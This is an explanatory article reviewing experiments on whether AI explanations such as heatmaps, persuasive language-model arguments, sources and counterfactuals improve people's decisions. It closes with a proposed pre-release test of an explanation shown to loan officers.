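| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Chance is 50%, so the two least accurate heatmaps were nearly useless. Nobody in those groups scored above 75%. The drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because the heatmaps already helped very little at 70%.

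The comparison between 100% and 85% is inconclusive. With about 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of 8.6 points or more, and the observed difference was 6.6. A lender choosing between two attribution methods therefore can't tell from this study whether a slightly better faithfulness score will matter to its loan officers.

Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Among participants who saw them, accuracy clustered either high or near chance. Most of these participants named the wrong pattern or none, and some who predicted well still named the wrong one. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people with flawed heatmaps had little sense of how well they were doing.

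Participants had no prior knowledge to rely on in this task, which made the effect of the heatmap easy to isolate. But loan officers know a lot about borrowers, so they might notice an absurd explanation or fill its gaps with their own assumptions.

### Persuasive explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested whether such arguments improve decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

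None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found their exaggerated language off-putting.

About 31% of the people who saw a prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% of those who saw either style of persuasive explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support making explanations more persuasive.

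The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. For every written explanation, the timer started only after the whole text had appeared on the screen, word by word, so the reported times leave out much of the reading time.

Newer models might write more useful explanations. Marusich and colleagues compared texts from more recent models and did not expect different results, but they did not test those texts on people.

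### More acceptance is not better judgement

The most recent experiment shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without clearly improving anyone's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on photographs and technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the advice was right, according to three car experts.

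| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 3 points, but most of this gain could have come from people agreeing more often with a model that was right 75% of the time. If explanations had made people accept an extra 5% of all advice, right or wrong, accuracy would have gained 3.75 points from the right advice and lost 1.25 points from the wrong advice, for a net gain of 2.5 points. If the model had been right only 25% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

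The better people can tell right advice from wrong, the wider the gap between how often they accept each. Without explanations, people accepted 69.9% of the right advice and 60.0% of the wrong advice, a gap of 9.9 points. With explanations, the gap was 12.3 points, an increase well within the range of chance.

The study cannot rule out that explanations affect how often people catch errors, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, which left few chances to measure this. The results are compatible with people rejecting anywhere from about 32% to 44% of wrong advice with explanations, compared with 40% without.

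Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was 75% accurate. Such results are typical. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also cite an analysis which found that AI help improved performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement.

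Some participants also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Seeing verdicts that disagreed had almost no effect. A lender would probably face a similar risk if it showed officers two attribution methods that agree.

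### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Explanations are more likely to help when readers can use them to check the model's answer. If a loan officer learns that recorded debt lowered an applicant's score, they can compare the record with the applicant's bank statement in a minute or two. But they can't use anything in the applicant's file to check the statement "income contributed 0.225".

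Kim and colleagues tested checkable information directly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI system:

| Form of the answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

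People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, which gave readers another way to catch an error. One answer said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Operators who edit out such contradictions may therefore remove a useful warning.

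Checking takes time, and many people don't do it. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people opened one, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question and were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% when they didn't. If opening the source caused the whole improvement, each additional right answer took more than nine minutes of extra work. The true figure is uncertain because people chose when to open a source.

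Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the consequences of a mistake, so higher stakes can make checking worthwhile. People are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet.

Counterfactuals are also easy to check if the reader can query the model, which may be one reason they did well in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. But they helped most clearly when the model's prediction was right, and in those cases they also made participants rely on the model more. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from participants agreeing with the model more often rather than judging better.

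### When readers decide first or know something the model doesn't

In the third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before they learned that a model existed. Those who later saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than people shown the formula in the earlier experiments. Making their own estimates first probably gave them a chance to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. This result is weaker evidence than the others because it compares separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups.

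Asking for a decision first also lets researchers measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If an officer first puts the chance of repayment at 40%, sees a score of 80% from the model and settles on 60%, the weight given to the model's score is 20/40, or 0.5. A high weight is not necessarily good, because the model may be wrong.

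Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures that have improved reliance. It interrupts quick acceptance of a model's advice, for example by withholding the advice until the reader has made a decision. This takes extra effort on every case, including the many where the model is right. Highlighting unusual cases, as in the last apartment experiment, takes less effort. A lender could mark applications unlike any past borrower's and, for those alone, ask officers to decide before they see the score.

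Readers also need some knowledge that the model lacks. People who priced an unusual apartment without a model were more accurate than those who had one. They evidently knew that a second bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, and the model's advice made others rely less on this knowledge. In the used-car study, participants who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice.

Baer and colleagues describe an earlier bird identification experiment in which incorrect explanations hurt non-experts the most. An officer who knows local employers may be able to use an attribution to see what the model has missed, but a new employee without that knowledge has little basis for disagreeing with the attribution.

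### A small test before release

Most of these experiments used online volunteers, and 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on novices. Their results may not apply to a particular lender's staff, so the lender should run its own test. For an explanation aimed at loan officers, a reasonable design is:

1. Write down the purpose and the result that would stop the release. For example, the team could decide not to release the explanation if officers catch fewer errors with it.
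2. Recruit 40 of the people who will use it, and randomly give half of them the score alone and half the score with the explanation. If more people are available, a third group can get a placebo, such as the attribution for a different applicant.
3. Choose 20 past applications, including eight in which the model's advice is wrong. Defaults are a poor guide here, because a good decision can have a bad outcome. It is better to plant errors with a clear answer, such as a monthly income in the annual field, and include documents that reveal them.
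4. Keep the conditions realistic, including the time limit. Officers should decide before seeing the score only if they will do so in the finished product, because this step changes how they behave.
5. Ask a few prediction questions, such as what the model would score the applicant if her debt were low. The team can get the right answers by querying the model.
6. Record acceptance of right advice, rejection of wrong advice and the total time, including reading. Satisfaction ratings can help improve the layout but shouldn't decide the release.

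This test can detect only large effects. Each group makes 160 decisions on wrong advice, which is enough to reliably detect a change of about 15 percentage points in the share of wrong advice that officers reject. If officers differ a lot in skill, the change would have to be somewhat larger. Detecting a change of five points would take about 1,500 such decisions per group. A small test can therefore reveal that an explanation is harmful, but finding no difference doesn't show that the explanation is safe.

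The team also has to adjust for the planted errors, because 40% of the advice in the test is wrong. Suppose the live model is right 90% of the time and the test gives these results:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Expected live accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Score with explanation | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Always following the model | 100% | 0% | 90% |

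The explanation raises expected accuracy by eight points, but it also raises the share of errors that officers miss from 60% to 70%. If the lender employs officers to catch errors, it should not release this explanation. It could instead show them the recorded inputs beside the applicant's documents, then repeat the test with new officers.
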